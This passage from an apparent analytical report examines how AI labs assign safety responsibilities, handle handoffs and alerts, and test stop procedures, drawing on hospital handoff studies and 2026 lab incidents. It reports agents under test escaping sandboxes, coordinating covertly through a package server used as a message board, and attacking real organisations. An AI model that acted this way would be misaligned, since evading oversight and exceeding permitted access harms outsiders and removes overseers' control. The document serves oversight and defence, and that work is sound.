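If half of the work crosses a boundary, the ratio is 1.5, so a handoff is 1.5 times as likely to lead to an incident as a step inside one team. If 90% of the work crosses a boundary, the ratio is about 0.17, so a handoff is only about a sixth as likely to lead to one. The table shows how the ratio changes if a stricter coding rule also reduces the 60 incidents to 40.

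| Share of work that crosses a boundary | Rate ratio with 60 of 100 incidents | Rate ratio with 40 of 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.07 |

No AI lab appears to have published the share of steps in its work that cross a boundary between teams or organisations. Measuring this would be difficult, because a "step" could be a message, a code change or the release of a model. The steps that cross a boundary also have to be comparable to those that don't. If a lab sends its most dangerous models to a separate testing team and lets other teams test the harmless ones themselves, its handoffs will look risky because of the models they involve.

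Chen and colleagues do give a failure rate for one kind of handoff, the assignment of a reported problem to a team at Microsoft. About 9% of the incidents that monitors detected went to the wrong team first, and 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people reported changed teams. People reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services, so the generative AI services relied more on human reports, which were assigned less accurately.

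This kind of figure can help test whether serious harm concentrates at handoffs, but the comparison also needs a figure for how often a team received the right report and then misdiagnosed the problem, which the study does not give. A wrongly assigned report also takes up time without necessarily harming anyone. Generative AI incidents took longer to fix, averaging 1.12 units of time against 0.65 for other services (Microsoft does not disclose the unit). But the gap remained among incidents that monitors had detected, so misdirected reports from people cannot be the whole explanation.

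New reporting laws will mostly produce more incident reports, not a count of all handoffs, which is needed to calculate how often handoffs lead to serious harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, which excludes near misses. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI. Even a complete set of near misses would leave out the ordinary handoffs in which nothing went wrong.

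### How investigations can exaggerate handoffs

An investigator who knows how an incident ended can easily pick out the message that might have prevented it, but the people who received that message had to judge it alongside many others. Suppose a lab's staff fail to pass on half of all vague warnings, and every incident is preceded by four such warnings. Chance alone would leave at least one warning unshared in 94% of incidents (1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 0.94). The investigator would find an unshared warning almost every time, even if passing on warnings made no difference. This is a reason for caution about the security alert of 27 June at OpenAI.

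Publicity may also distort the sample. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database has too many attention-grabbing cases because it depends on journalists. An incident that involves two companies is more likely to become public, because either company can disclose it and they may end up in court. If incidents between companies and incidents inside one team are equally common, but 30% of the first kind become public and only 10% of the second, a public database will contain three times as many incidents between companies. Public cases may therefore overrepresent failures between companies and underrepresent those between a company's own teams, which outsiders seldom hear about.

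The method of investigation also affects which failures investigators find. In 2009 Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel compared eight accident investigation manuals and summed up the problem as "what you look for is what you find". This applies to STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which uses Leveson's STAMP model to analyse hazards before an accident happens. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends it on the grounds that analysts cannot understand a complex system's failures by examining its components one at a time. That is a good reason to use it, but a method that starts from the connections between people and machines will tend to find faulty connections. Microsoft's engineers, by contrast, needed to restore a service and recorded worn-out chips and wrong settings. The seven-step procedure used for the Cruise collision is also likely to find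 problems at handoffs, because the analyst has to mark every boundary.

Finally, companies may prefer explanations that make them seem less to blame. Popchanovska and colleagues draw on a theory of crisis communication that sorts public responses into denying responsibility, playing it down, and making amends. Blaming a failure of communication is a convenient way to play it down, since it implies that nobody meant any harm and that a new procedure will fix the problem. Anthropic's first account of the Irregular incidents stressed the operational failure, and the company later put more of the blame on its models.

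Companies do not always give this explanation. xAI blamed one employee for Grok's behaviour in May 2025 and a bug for its behaviour in July. A company's account deserves more weight if it identifies what one group knew, when it knew it and who never heard about it, and very little if it only mentions "miscommunication".

### What hospitals learned about LEVERAGE

Hospitals have tested whether better handoffs reduce harm. In North America, residents (doctors in training) hand their patients over to colleagues at each change of shift. The I-PASS programme teaches them to do this in a fixed order, aloud and in writing. It is named after the five elements in the table, which also shows how each might apply to the invented company that used a model to sort patients' messages.

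| Element | At a change of shift | When a contractor delivers new labels | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How much harm a wrong label could do | Information is lost |
| Patient summary | What has happened and what the plan is | What changed in the labelling guide, and why | Information is lost |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Who will review the change for medical risk | Nobody owns the task |
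| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and how to respond | What to do if urgent messages go missing | The person warned cannot act, if the plan gives them authority |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | The model team explains what "routine" now means | Assumptions differ |

In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied the I-PASS handoff program in children's units at nine hospitals, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error injured a patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handoffs took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4), so the extra work was mainly training and supervision. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and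 a one-hour practice session, and senior doctors observed their handoffs and gave feedback.

The study compared each hospital with itself before and after the programme, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have affected the result. To reduce this risk, the researchers started the programme at three different times across the hospitals and measured each hospital in the same months of the year before and after. Injuries that better care could not have prevented stayed about the same, at 3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions, which is some evidence against a general improvement in patients' health or a general drop in recording. The doctors who classified the incidents did not know which period each came from, but the nurses who collected them did. The researchers acknowledged that their design could not prove I-PASS caused the improvement.

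Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals in the trial, but errors fell significantly at only six. After allowing for the number of admissions, about two-thirds of the net reduction came from the two hospitals with the highest initial error rates, both above 50 per 100 admissions. Medication errors made up almost half of all errors before the programme and did not fall significantly, so even in this successful trial a large share of errors hardly responded to better handoffs.

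Later studies have had conflicting results on the effect on patients. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2022) extended the programme to residents from several specialties in 32 hospitals. Reported adverse events related to handoffs fell by nearly half, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). This measure is weaker than the one in the 2014 study, where nurses searched patients' records for errors of every kind, because a course on handoffs might change which events people report and which they attribute to a handoff.

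The study with the strongest design found no clear reduction in preventable adverse events. It was a stepped-wedge trial in six children's intensive care units in Argentina, in which every unit began with its usual practice and switched to the new one at a randomly assigned time. The Chinese-language summary *在阿根廷的儿科重症监护病房中改善交接和减少不良事件的计划的实施* (2021) reports that staff followed the handoff procedure much more closely, but preventable adverse events stayed at 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days. The 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio was 0.74 to 1.34, so the trial could not rule out a reduction of about a quarter or an increase of about a third. The 30% reduction in the 2014 study lies just outside that range.

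*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar split. Most elements of the handoffs were still better 18 months after the intervention, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. Those outcomes may depend little on what one resident tells another. Together, the studies give good evidence that training improves handoffs and mixed evidence that patients benefit.

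None of these studies tests LEVERAGE fully, because none compared I-PASS with another safety measure that took the same effort. They show that better handoffs can be worthwhile, but a hospital might have prevented more injuries by spending the same hours on medication checks.

How well the results apply to AI is also uncertain. Residents perform the same handoff many times, with colleagues who have similar training, and both sides can examine the patient. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* treats the programme's use by more experienced doctors and in other settings as an open question even within medicine. The closest equivalents in an AI company are probably shift changes among on-call engineers and the transfer of an incident from one response team to another. With a summary and an action list, OpenAI's incident leaders might have learned about the message board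 on 5 July.

A structured handoff would have helped less with Irregular's tests, where somebody had to check the connection itself. It also would not have changed the minds of the OpenAI executives who received warnings about monitoring and went ahead.

### A study that could settle the claim for AI

Testing all three claims would require access to several labs' internal records. Ezell and colleagues point out that public data leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. Public data also seldom include messages between teams. The sample should include every serious incident over a fixed period, along with near misses and dangerous faults that staff caught in testing. Before opening the files, the researchers would publish their definition of a boundary and their rule for deciding that a handoff had failed. They would then test PRESENCE by measuring the share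 of incidents that met the rule.

For CONCENTRATION, the researchers would not have to count every step that anyone took. They could use a case–control design, a common way of studying rare diseases. For each failed step that contributed to an incident, they would draw five ordinary steps at random from the same period and from work of similar risk. Suppose that 120 of 200 failed steps crossed a boundary, and so did 500 of 1,000 ordinary steps. The odds ratio, which is close to the rate ratio when failures are rare, would be

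(120 / 80) / (500 / 500) = 1.5

with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.0. That would support CONCENTRATION. With 40 failed steps and 200 ordinary ones in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0.75 to 3.0 and would settle nothing. Few labs are likely to have enough serious failures to do this alone, so they would have to pool their records.

To reduce hindsight bias, coders would read each file only up to the step in question, with failed and ordinary steps mixed together and the company's own explanation removed. They would judge whether the person taking over had the information and authority to do the work safely. Two coders would judge each file separately, preferably using different investigation methods.

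The coders should expect to disagree. Chen and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.93 on root causes in the best of several rounds, but their categories were technical. The doctors in the 2014 I-PASS study reached a kappa of only 0.44 when they judged whether an injury had been preventable, which is closer to the judgement required here. The researchers should therefore report whether the odds ratio stays above 1 when they use each coder's answers alone.

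Testing LEVERAGE requires a trial that compares two remedies. Teams would switch at randomly assigned times to either a structured handoff or an alternative that took the same number of hours, such as more testing within the team. Harm to outsiders would be too rare to use as the main outcome, so the researchers could instead count the serious faults that reached the next stage of work, weighting each by the harm it could have done. They would also track faults that neither remedy should affect, such as failed hardware, much as the I-PASS study tracked injuries that nobody could have prevented. If those faults also fell, something other than the remedies had probably changed. If the extra testing stopped as many serious faults as the structured handoffs did, LEVERAGE would be false for those teams, even if the odds ratio had supported it.

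## Assigning safety responsibilities inside a lab

No AI lab appears to have published a trial that compares better handoffs with other remedies, so labs have to assign responsibilities on weaker evidence, such as incident records. These records show which questions had no agreed answer when staff needed one, and a lab can settle such questions before it starts risky work. For example, nobody at Cruise had the job of making sure that regulators understood what its car had done. OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a run could continue, and the company has not disclosed whether they could have ordered it to stop.

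### Starting from decisions

When assigning safety responsibilities, it is more useful to start from the decisions people will have to make than from an organisation chart. The chart shows who manages whom, but not whether an engineer on call at 3 a.m. may end another team's test.

1. List the consequential decisions. Five recur in the incidents: starting a high-risk run, connecting a tool or network, continuing after an alert, releasing a model, and restoring a service or test that someone has stopped.
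2. Name one accountable owner for each decision. The owner can be a post that several people fill in shifts, but not a committee.
3. For each decision, write down who must be told, who may stop the work and who may restart it.
4. At each handoff, write down the assumptions that each side relies on, and name the person who verifies each one.

Continuing a run after an alert is easy to leave off the list of decisions because it requires no action. If nobody has to decide, the run continues by default while several people assume that someone else is considering the alert. Listing "continue" as a decision requires one person to write it beside their name and give a reason.

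Many people in a lab should be able to stop a test, but very few should be able to restart it. Restarting by mistake can expose outsiders to the original danger, whereas stopping by mistake usually wastes some hours of work. Whoever restarts a test should first read what the people who stopped it found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July 2026, when the leaders of its incident response still did not know about the agents' message board.

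Labs should choose whom to tell by what each person could recognise. If agents use a package server as a message board, a security engineer may see a curious use of the server, while an alignment researcher may see agents coordinating without permission. Telling everyone is less effective than choosing the right people. Cruise had 77 people in its online "war room", yet word that its car had dragged a pedestrian did not reach the paralegal who wrote the report to its regulator.

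### A responsibility table for one outside evaluation

Suppose a lab hires a testing firm to measure how well an unreleased model can attack a fictional company's network. The lab has switched off the model's filters against hacking, and the firm runs the machines. The roles in this table are invented, and a small lab could combine some of them.

| Decision | Accountable owner | Must be told | May stop the work | May restart it |
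|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a batch of runs | Lab's evaluation lead | Firm's test director; lab's security officer on duty | Anyone at either company who works on the test | Evaluation lead, if no alert caused the stop |
| Connect a tool or open a network route | Lab's head of research security | Evaluation lead; test director; duty officer | Duty officer; test director | Head of research security |
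| Continue after an alert | Lab's duty officer | Evaluation lead; test director; alignment researcher on call | Anyone at either company who receives the alert | Head of research security |
| Warn outsiders who may be affected | Lab's incident lead | Lab's lawyers; test director | Nobody; lawyers may correct the wording | Does not apply |
| Resume testing after an alert | Lab's head of research security | Everyone who heard about the alert, with a written account of its cause | Anyone who could have stopped the original batch | Head of research security |
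| Release the model | Executive in charge of releases | Board's safety committee; evaluation lead; test director | Chief executive; head of safety | The same executive, once whoever stopped the release agrees in writing |

The table has the duty officer decide whether a hacking test continues after an alert, because the evaluation lead also needs the results, often by a deadline. There is a good argument for letting the evaluation lead decide, since that person probably knows best whether an alert is normal for such a test. The evaluation lead can still explain why the alert looks harmless.

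The lab is responsible for every decision, even though the firm controls the machines, because the lab chose to hand over a model without its filters. The firm's staff can stop the test because they may notice trouble first. The contract has to give them that right explicitly, or a junior engineer at the firm may hesitate to interrupt an important customer's work.

A second table covers the assumptions.

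| Assumption | Who relies on it | Who verifies it, and how | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test machines cannot reach the internet | The lab, and every outside organisation | Firm's network engineer tries to open an outside page from a test machine; a lab engineer does the same with a separate script | Before each batch and after any network change |
| The invented company's name and addresses belong to nobody | The firm, and any real company with a similar name | Test director searches public registers | On the day of each batch |
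| Every task has a permitted solution | The lab, when it interprets the scores | An engineer who did not write the task solves it | Before the task enters the test |
| The prompt and the network have the same limits | Both companies | Evaluation lead compares the final prompt with the list of reachable machines | After any change to either |
| The stop command ends every run | Everyone with the right to stop | Duty officer stops a harmless run and looks for processes that are still active | Before the first batch |

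Each entry in the table's third column describes a check a person does that could show the assumption is wrong, so a signature would not count as verification.

Suppose an alert goes off at 2 a.m. because a test machine has contacted an unfamiliar address. The duty officer finds that the address is not on the list of reachable machines, stops the batch, and calls the test director and the alignment researcher. The test director discovers that a colleague changed a firewall rule at six the previous evening and that nobody repeated the connection check. The incident lead warns the owner of the address. At 11 a.m. the head of research security reads a page about the cause, sees that both engineers have now repeated the check, and lets testing resume. The evaluation lead loses nine hours of results. If the duty officer had needed the evaluation lead's permission to stop the batch, the agents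 might have kept running until morning.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident contains the most detailed published plan of this kind. The company is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Signs such as an attempt to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or interference with another company's security will trigger escalation according to their severity. The plan will specify which teams must take part in each response and who may pause work, isolate systems, contact affected parties and approve restoration.

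OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if a serious alert pages them and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive. Work therefore stops if the teams are still unsure, whereas under an ordinary arrangement it would continue until someone showed that it was dangerous.

The rule might have changed the outcome of the alert on 27 June, when responders confirmed that agents were using an improvised message board but advised against stopping. The activity was real, so they should have paused the run under the rule's literal wording. But the rule may not have covered this alert, which came from a network security tool, because OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Staff might also call an alert a "false positive" when the behaviour is real but they consider it normal for a hacking test. OpenAI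 could prevent this by limiting the term to cases where the reported activity did not happen or was within the test's written scope.

Software agents can also do a lot in thirty minutes. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents uploaded the file that exposed Hugging Face's secrets at 04:35 on 11 July, and the secrets were on the message board at 05:04. If that upload had triggered the first alert, staff who took the full thirty minutes to respond would have been a minute too late. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day earlier, but the next attack may give less warning. The company is therefore working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers a page promptly, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

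Much of the plan was not yet in place in August 2026. OpenAI listed the new protocol under the heading "Changes made", but wrote that it "is developing" the escalation triggers and "will identify" the teams. It was also still developing a tool to halt evaluations of a given type across the company. The paging system and the 30-minute expectation were in place. OpenAI's blog post from the same day adds that the company had made monitoring of written reasoning compulsory for training runs and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

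OpenAI also stopped some work, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as the company's first pause in AI development for safety reasons. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It had also rated an unreleased model, Astra, as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its Preparedness Framework already committed it to pausing development at that level. A commitment like this makes it easier to stop because the lab sets the threshold before it has a launch date to protect, though people still decide whether a model has reached that threshold.

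OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff above the response teams. The group assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees this work. Since the advisory group's role is to recommend, the accountable owner of a release must be one of the leaders it advises.

### Anthropic's requirements and Google's framework

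Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, goes into more detail about checks than about decision rights. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely depended on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices:

- By default, the test runs in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself. The partner verifies this before every evaluation.
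- The partner first has the model look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Someone confirms that each task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it.
- The prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network limits as instructions. A partner should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access.
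- A monitor that has been given the test's scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

The guidance on wording is a direct response to the Irregular incidents, in which the prompts contained a false claim about the network. An instruction stays valid even if someone has left a connection open.

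By the time Anthropic published the list, it had put these practices in place and resumed outside cybersecurity evaluations. Internally, it had built a classifier that blocks an agent's escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review. In the post, Anthropic promises further guidance for partners with access to Mythos 5. The existing list applies in full to cybersecurity tests, so it might not have covered an alignment evaluation like the one in which Trajectory Labs' agents probed Epoch AI's website.

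The list covers assumptions more thoroughly than the responsibility table but is less specific about who is responsible. It includes what a partner should verify, but not who at Anthropic receives the result. The monitor alerts "a human", but Anthropic doesn't specify that person's job or who may approve another run. The contracts may contain this information. If they don't, a partner could carry out every check and still have nobody to contact about a problem outside working hours.

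Google has published less about who decides. The governance section of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is one paragraph. It describes responsibilities as clearly defined and allocated at every level, and mentions escalation procedures, but names no post or body. The framework also lets staff skip a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk. Google has not publicly identified who makes this decision.

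Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* describes some of the company's oversight of model releases. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the releases, and a council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board complements the launch reviews. However, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises its dependence on internal judgement.

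A release forum also acts too late to prevent incidents that happen during testing, as some did in 2026. For models that pose a misuse risk, Google's framework requires safeguards to reduce the remaining risk before external deployment, but not before internal deployment or further development.

The table compares these published arrangements. A blank answer does not show that a company has no internal rule.

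| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a dangerous run? | Staff who receive the page | Software ends it, then alerts a person | Not identified |
| Who may restart it? | New protocol will settle this | Not identified | Not identified |
| Who approves a release? | Leaders, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Not covered in the August post | Launch Review forum |
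| Who checks a partner's network? | Not settled in the August plan | The partner, before every evaluation | Not identified |

Restarting is the weakest row, but two organisations have set useful conditions for it. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring of 2026, it set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. After agents attacked real people and organisations during one of its tests, the UK AI Security Institute publicly committed to three changes before resuming its riskiest evaluations: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made all three by the time it resumed most of its work, about two months later. Conditions are harder to relax as a deadline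 approaches if they were written when the work stopped.

### Three lines of defence

Companies in finance and other industries often divide risk work using the three lines of defence model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI companies could use it.

The people who build and run AI systems are the first line, and they are responsible for the risks their work creates. In a research lab, this responsibility starts with the leader of each project and rises to an executive such as the chief scientist. Risk, legal and compliance staff are the second line. They advise and challenge the first line and monitor how it manages risk. Internal audit is the third line, which assesses the work of the other two and reports to the board instead of to management. Board members usually work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they need an independent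 account from someone inside the company.

In the outside evaluation example, the evaluation lead belongs with the builders and the duty officer with the risk staff. An internal auditor would not take part in the test, but some weeks later might pick a batch and ask for evidence that both engineers tried the connection.

Schuett also lists objections to the model. Builders may have strong incentives to put profit before safety. Risk staff may work so closely with the builders that they adopt their attitudes, or may know too little about the technology to challenge them. They may also not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. NASA's flight reviewers came to ratify the project groups' assessments in the same way. The structure is expensive, and it can create false security because everyone knows that several other people are responsible too. Auditors in other industries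 have a reputation for arriving too late or siding with management.

Schuett takes these weaknesses seriously but thinks they do not discredit the model as a whole, and that it has improved over the years. In a 2015 survey, 75% of internal auditors who knew the model said that their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but perceived risk is a weak substitute for a measure of harm.

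The model is most useful to a lab for finding tasks that have no owner, such as when nobody can say who challenges the evaluation lead, or who tells the board when that challenge fails. Having three groups doesn't show that any of them is doing its job.

### A central safety team or safety staff in each team

The main argument for putting safety staff inside each research or product team is that someone who works with a system every day can often tell when its behaviour is odd, and can fix a small problem without filing a request. Embedding them removes a handoff and makes safety part of how the team builds things. The risk is that these staff share the team's deadlines, and perhaps a manager who decides their pay.

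A central team can apply the same standard everywhere and connect events that look minor on their own. OpenAI chose to centralise its incident response after July 2026, partly because the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its security or safety categories. A central team also has more freedom to disagree with a project's leader. But it depends on others for information, and the workload can overwhelm it.

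By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's teams were producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, faster than its reviewers could vet them. In April the company froze changes for about a month. Specialists in environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the shared system while the owners of the environments tested and repaired their own. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as rewarding cheating, and each flagged environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training.

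This arrangement combined common rules set centrally with repairs by the people who knew each environment. Reviewers sometimes dismissed an automated flag as a false positive when the environment really was flawed. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissal and wants reviewers to work more closely with environment owners. Both steps are reasonable, but closer contact could make reviewers more willing to accept an owner's excuses.

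The mixed arrangement seems best for a large lab. Safety staff can work inside a team while a manager outside it decides their pay and promotion. A central group can run the on-call rota, maintain the escalation rules and compare incidents across teams. Schuett warns that setting up a new risk group for AI can blur responsibility in a big company that already has a risk department, so the lab also needs to write down the boundaries between these groups. A lab with 40 staff may need only one person with real authority and a deputy for nights and holidays.

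### How easy it should be to stop

If it is easy to stop work, people will sometimes stop work that is harmless. The amount of disruption depends on how often this happens and how much each stop interrupts.

In a hypothetical lab, agents complete 10,000 runs a week, and 10 of them become dangerous. The monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises about 109 alerts a week, but only 9 of them (8%) are for dangerous runs. If every alert paused all testing for four hours, the lab would need 436 hours of pauses a week, more than the 168 hours available. Pausing only the flagged run would disrupt very little testing.

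The lab could make the monitor less sensitive. If it then caught 70% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 17 alerts a week, of which 7 would be real. People would probably take those alerts more seriously, but the monitor would miss 3 dangerous runs a week instead of 1.

To decide whether a pause is worthwhile, the lab can compare

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the alert is real, H is the harm that a pause would prevent and C is the cost of pausing. With the sensitive monitor, p is 0.08, so a pause makes sense if the harm would be more than about 12 times the cost. An hour's delay to one hacking test easily meets that condition if the alternative might be a break-in at another company. Withdrawing a product that hospitals are using might not, because the pause itself could hurt patients.

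False alarms are a good reason to improve the alarms and make pauses smaller, but not to take away someone's right to stop the work. The best argument for fewer alarms is that people stop believing them. Irregular has pointed out that ordinary security monitors flag much of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test, and Anthropic's reviewers have shown that staff can dismiss real problems along with false ones. But a person who needs three approvals to act on an alarm will also learn to ignore it.

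A sensible compromise is to let software pause a single run, let anyone on duty pause a batch, and require the duty officer to pause everything if the same warning sign appears in several runs. The threshold at which the software acts also needs an owner. Otherwise an engineer who is tired of interruptions could raise it and take over a safety decision without anyone noticing.

### Why another checker may not help

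Naming one owner for each decision exposes the lab to that person's mistakes. Two independent checks seem much safer. If each misses 10% of dangerous faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1% of those faults (0.1 × 0.1).

Misses often have a common cause, however, as they did when one labelling guide shaped both the training and the test data in the invented hospital case. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for this. If q is the probability that one check misses a fault, and β is the share of its misses that come from a cause affecting both checks, then

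P(both miss) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

When q is 0.1 and a fifth of the misses share a cause, this is 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264, or about 2.6%. Two checks still miss far fewer faults than one, but they miss more than two and a half times as many as the simple multiplication gives.

Adding a third check of the same kind would only reduce the figure to about 2.1%, because more checks of this kind cannot remove the 2% that comes from the shared cause. Halving the shared part, so that β is 0.1, would reduce the figure to 1.8% with just two checks. The lab would therefore gain more by having its second checker look at different evidence from the first than by hiring a third checker.

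In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan described other ways extra protection can fail. He warned against responding to the terrorist attacks of September 2001 by posting more guards at American nuclear sites. Any new guard might help an attacker. Guards may also make less effort because they expect colleagues to act, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

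Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives an example of the second problem. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the crash. One crash cannot establish that, since they might all have worked carefully from the same wrong drawing. He also raises another problem, that the most dedicated workers will work around a safety rule that gets in the way of finishing their jobs.

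A safeguard can add a danger, as the package service at OpenAI did. Engineers installed it partly so that test machines would not need to contact public software sites directly, but it became the agents' main way out.

It is uncertain how much these effects matter. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security force as managers added guards. Infiltration could make the larger force less secure, and reduced effort made this worse. Overconfidence made the system more vulnerable to infiltration but did not cause a failure by itself. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but Ghaffarzadegan built it from Sagan's own hypotheses and had no data on real guard forces.

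Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had measured the size of the effects and that small changes in the assumptions reversed the result. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each guard added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

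| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard helps under all three assumptions, but adding a sixth is useless under one and disastrous under another. Bunn doubted that real guards would lose all their effectiveness so quickly, and proposed using exercises to measure what happens. He also pointed out that a larger force makes it possible to require two people for critical tasks, as is routine in handling nuclear weapons.

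The same pattern appears if the two checkers in the beta-factor example make less effort. Each would have to miss about 27% of faults, instead of 10%, before the pair did worse than one careful checker. So the case for a second check on the most dangerous decisions is strong, but it is much weaker for a fifth.

A decision can have one accountable owner and several checkers, provided the checkers do not share in making it. The owner decides and answers for the result. Each checker examines a different named assumption, records a finding before seeing anyone else's, and has the right to stop the work if the assumption is false. Because no two checkers have the same task, each has less reason to expect a colleague to catch the problem.

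The connection check in the outside evaluation is an exception, because two engineers test the same assumption. The second test is useful only if it differs from the first. If the lab's engineer reruns the firm's script, and that script tests an address that the firewall happens to block, both engineers will report that the machine is offline even if it can reach other addresses. The lab's engineer should therefore write a separate script, try several kinds of connection and send the result to the duty officer before reading the firm's result.

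## Checking that the arrangements work

A lab can write down who should hear about an alert and who may stop the work, but it won't know whether an alert would reach those people at 3 a.m. until it tests this.

### Drills

The simplest drill is to plant a false warning. Two people, perhaps a security officer and an auditor, invent a realistic report and give it to a colleague who could plausibly have made it. Nobody else knows it is invented. For example, a researcher could report that agents are leaving each other notes on a package server, which a team at OpenAI really did notice in late May 2026. The researcher submits the report in the usual way, and the planners record when it reaches each person, how the wording changes and whether it reaches somebody who can stop the run. The planners end the drill before anyone contacts an outside company or the police.

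Some planted warnings should be vague, because real ones often are. Others should split the evidence between two teams, so that neither can see the problem alone. The main danger is that staff will mistake a real alert for a drill, so they need a firm rule to treat every warning as real.

A lab can also rehearse stopping its runs. Someone phones the duty officer in the early hours of a public holiday and asks for a harmless batch of runs to be stopped, including any on a partner's machines. The lab measures the time until the last process has ended, because a stop command may close the main program but leave agents working in the background. The evaluation lead then asks to restart the runs before anyone has explained the cause, and this request should be refused.

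The lab can also test whether the connection check on a partner's machines detects a machine that is online. Before any model is running, and with the partner's agreement, an engineer opens a route from one test machine to a web address that the lab owns. If the people who check the connection still report the machine as offline, their scripts need replacing.

Finally, an auditor can draw a random sample of closed alerts and check whether each one reached the right team. The auditor should decide who needed to know before looking at who was told. If 10% of closed alerts didn't reach the right team, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^30). If the figure is 1%, the chance is only 26%, so a clean sample doesn't rule out rare failures.

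Replaying old incidents is also useful, but it tests the software more than the people, because it doesn't show what the person who receives an alert would do next. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour behind its 2026 break-ins. The filters on its commercial model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two.

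### Three measures and how to game them

| Measure | How people could game it | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledgement | Software acknowledges every alert, or staff click without reading | The recipient writes a sentence about what the alert means |
| Time to a person with authority to stop | The lab counts an unread email as arrival, or leaves out warnings that never arrived | The clock stops when that person records a decision; lost warnings count as failures |
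| Share of warnings with a recorded outcome | Staff close everything as "expected behaviour", or discourage vague reports | An auditor samples closed warnings and watches the total number |

Suppose a lab plants eight warnings in three months, with these results:

| Warning | Minutes to acknowledgement | Minutes to a person who could stop the work | Outcome recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | Yes |
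| B | 3 | 14 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 22 | Yes |
| D | 4 | 25 | Yes |
| E | 5 | 41 | No |
| F | 6 | 190 | Yes |
| G | 2 | Never arrived | No |
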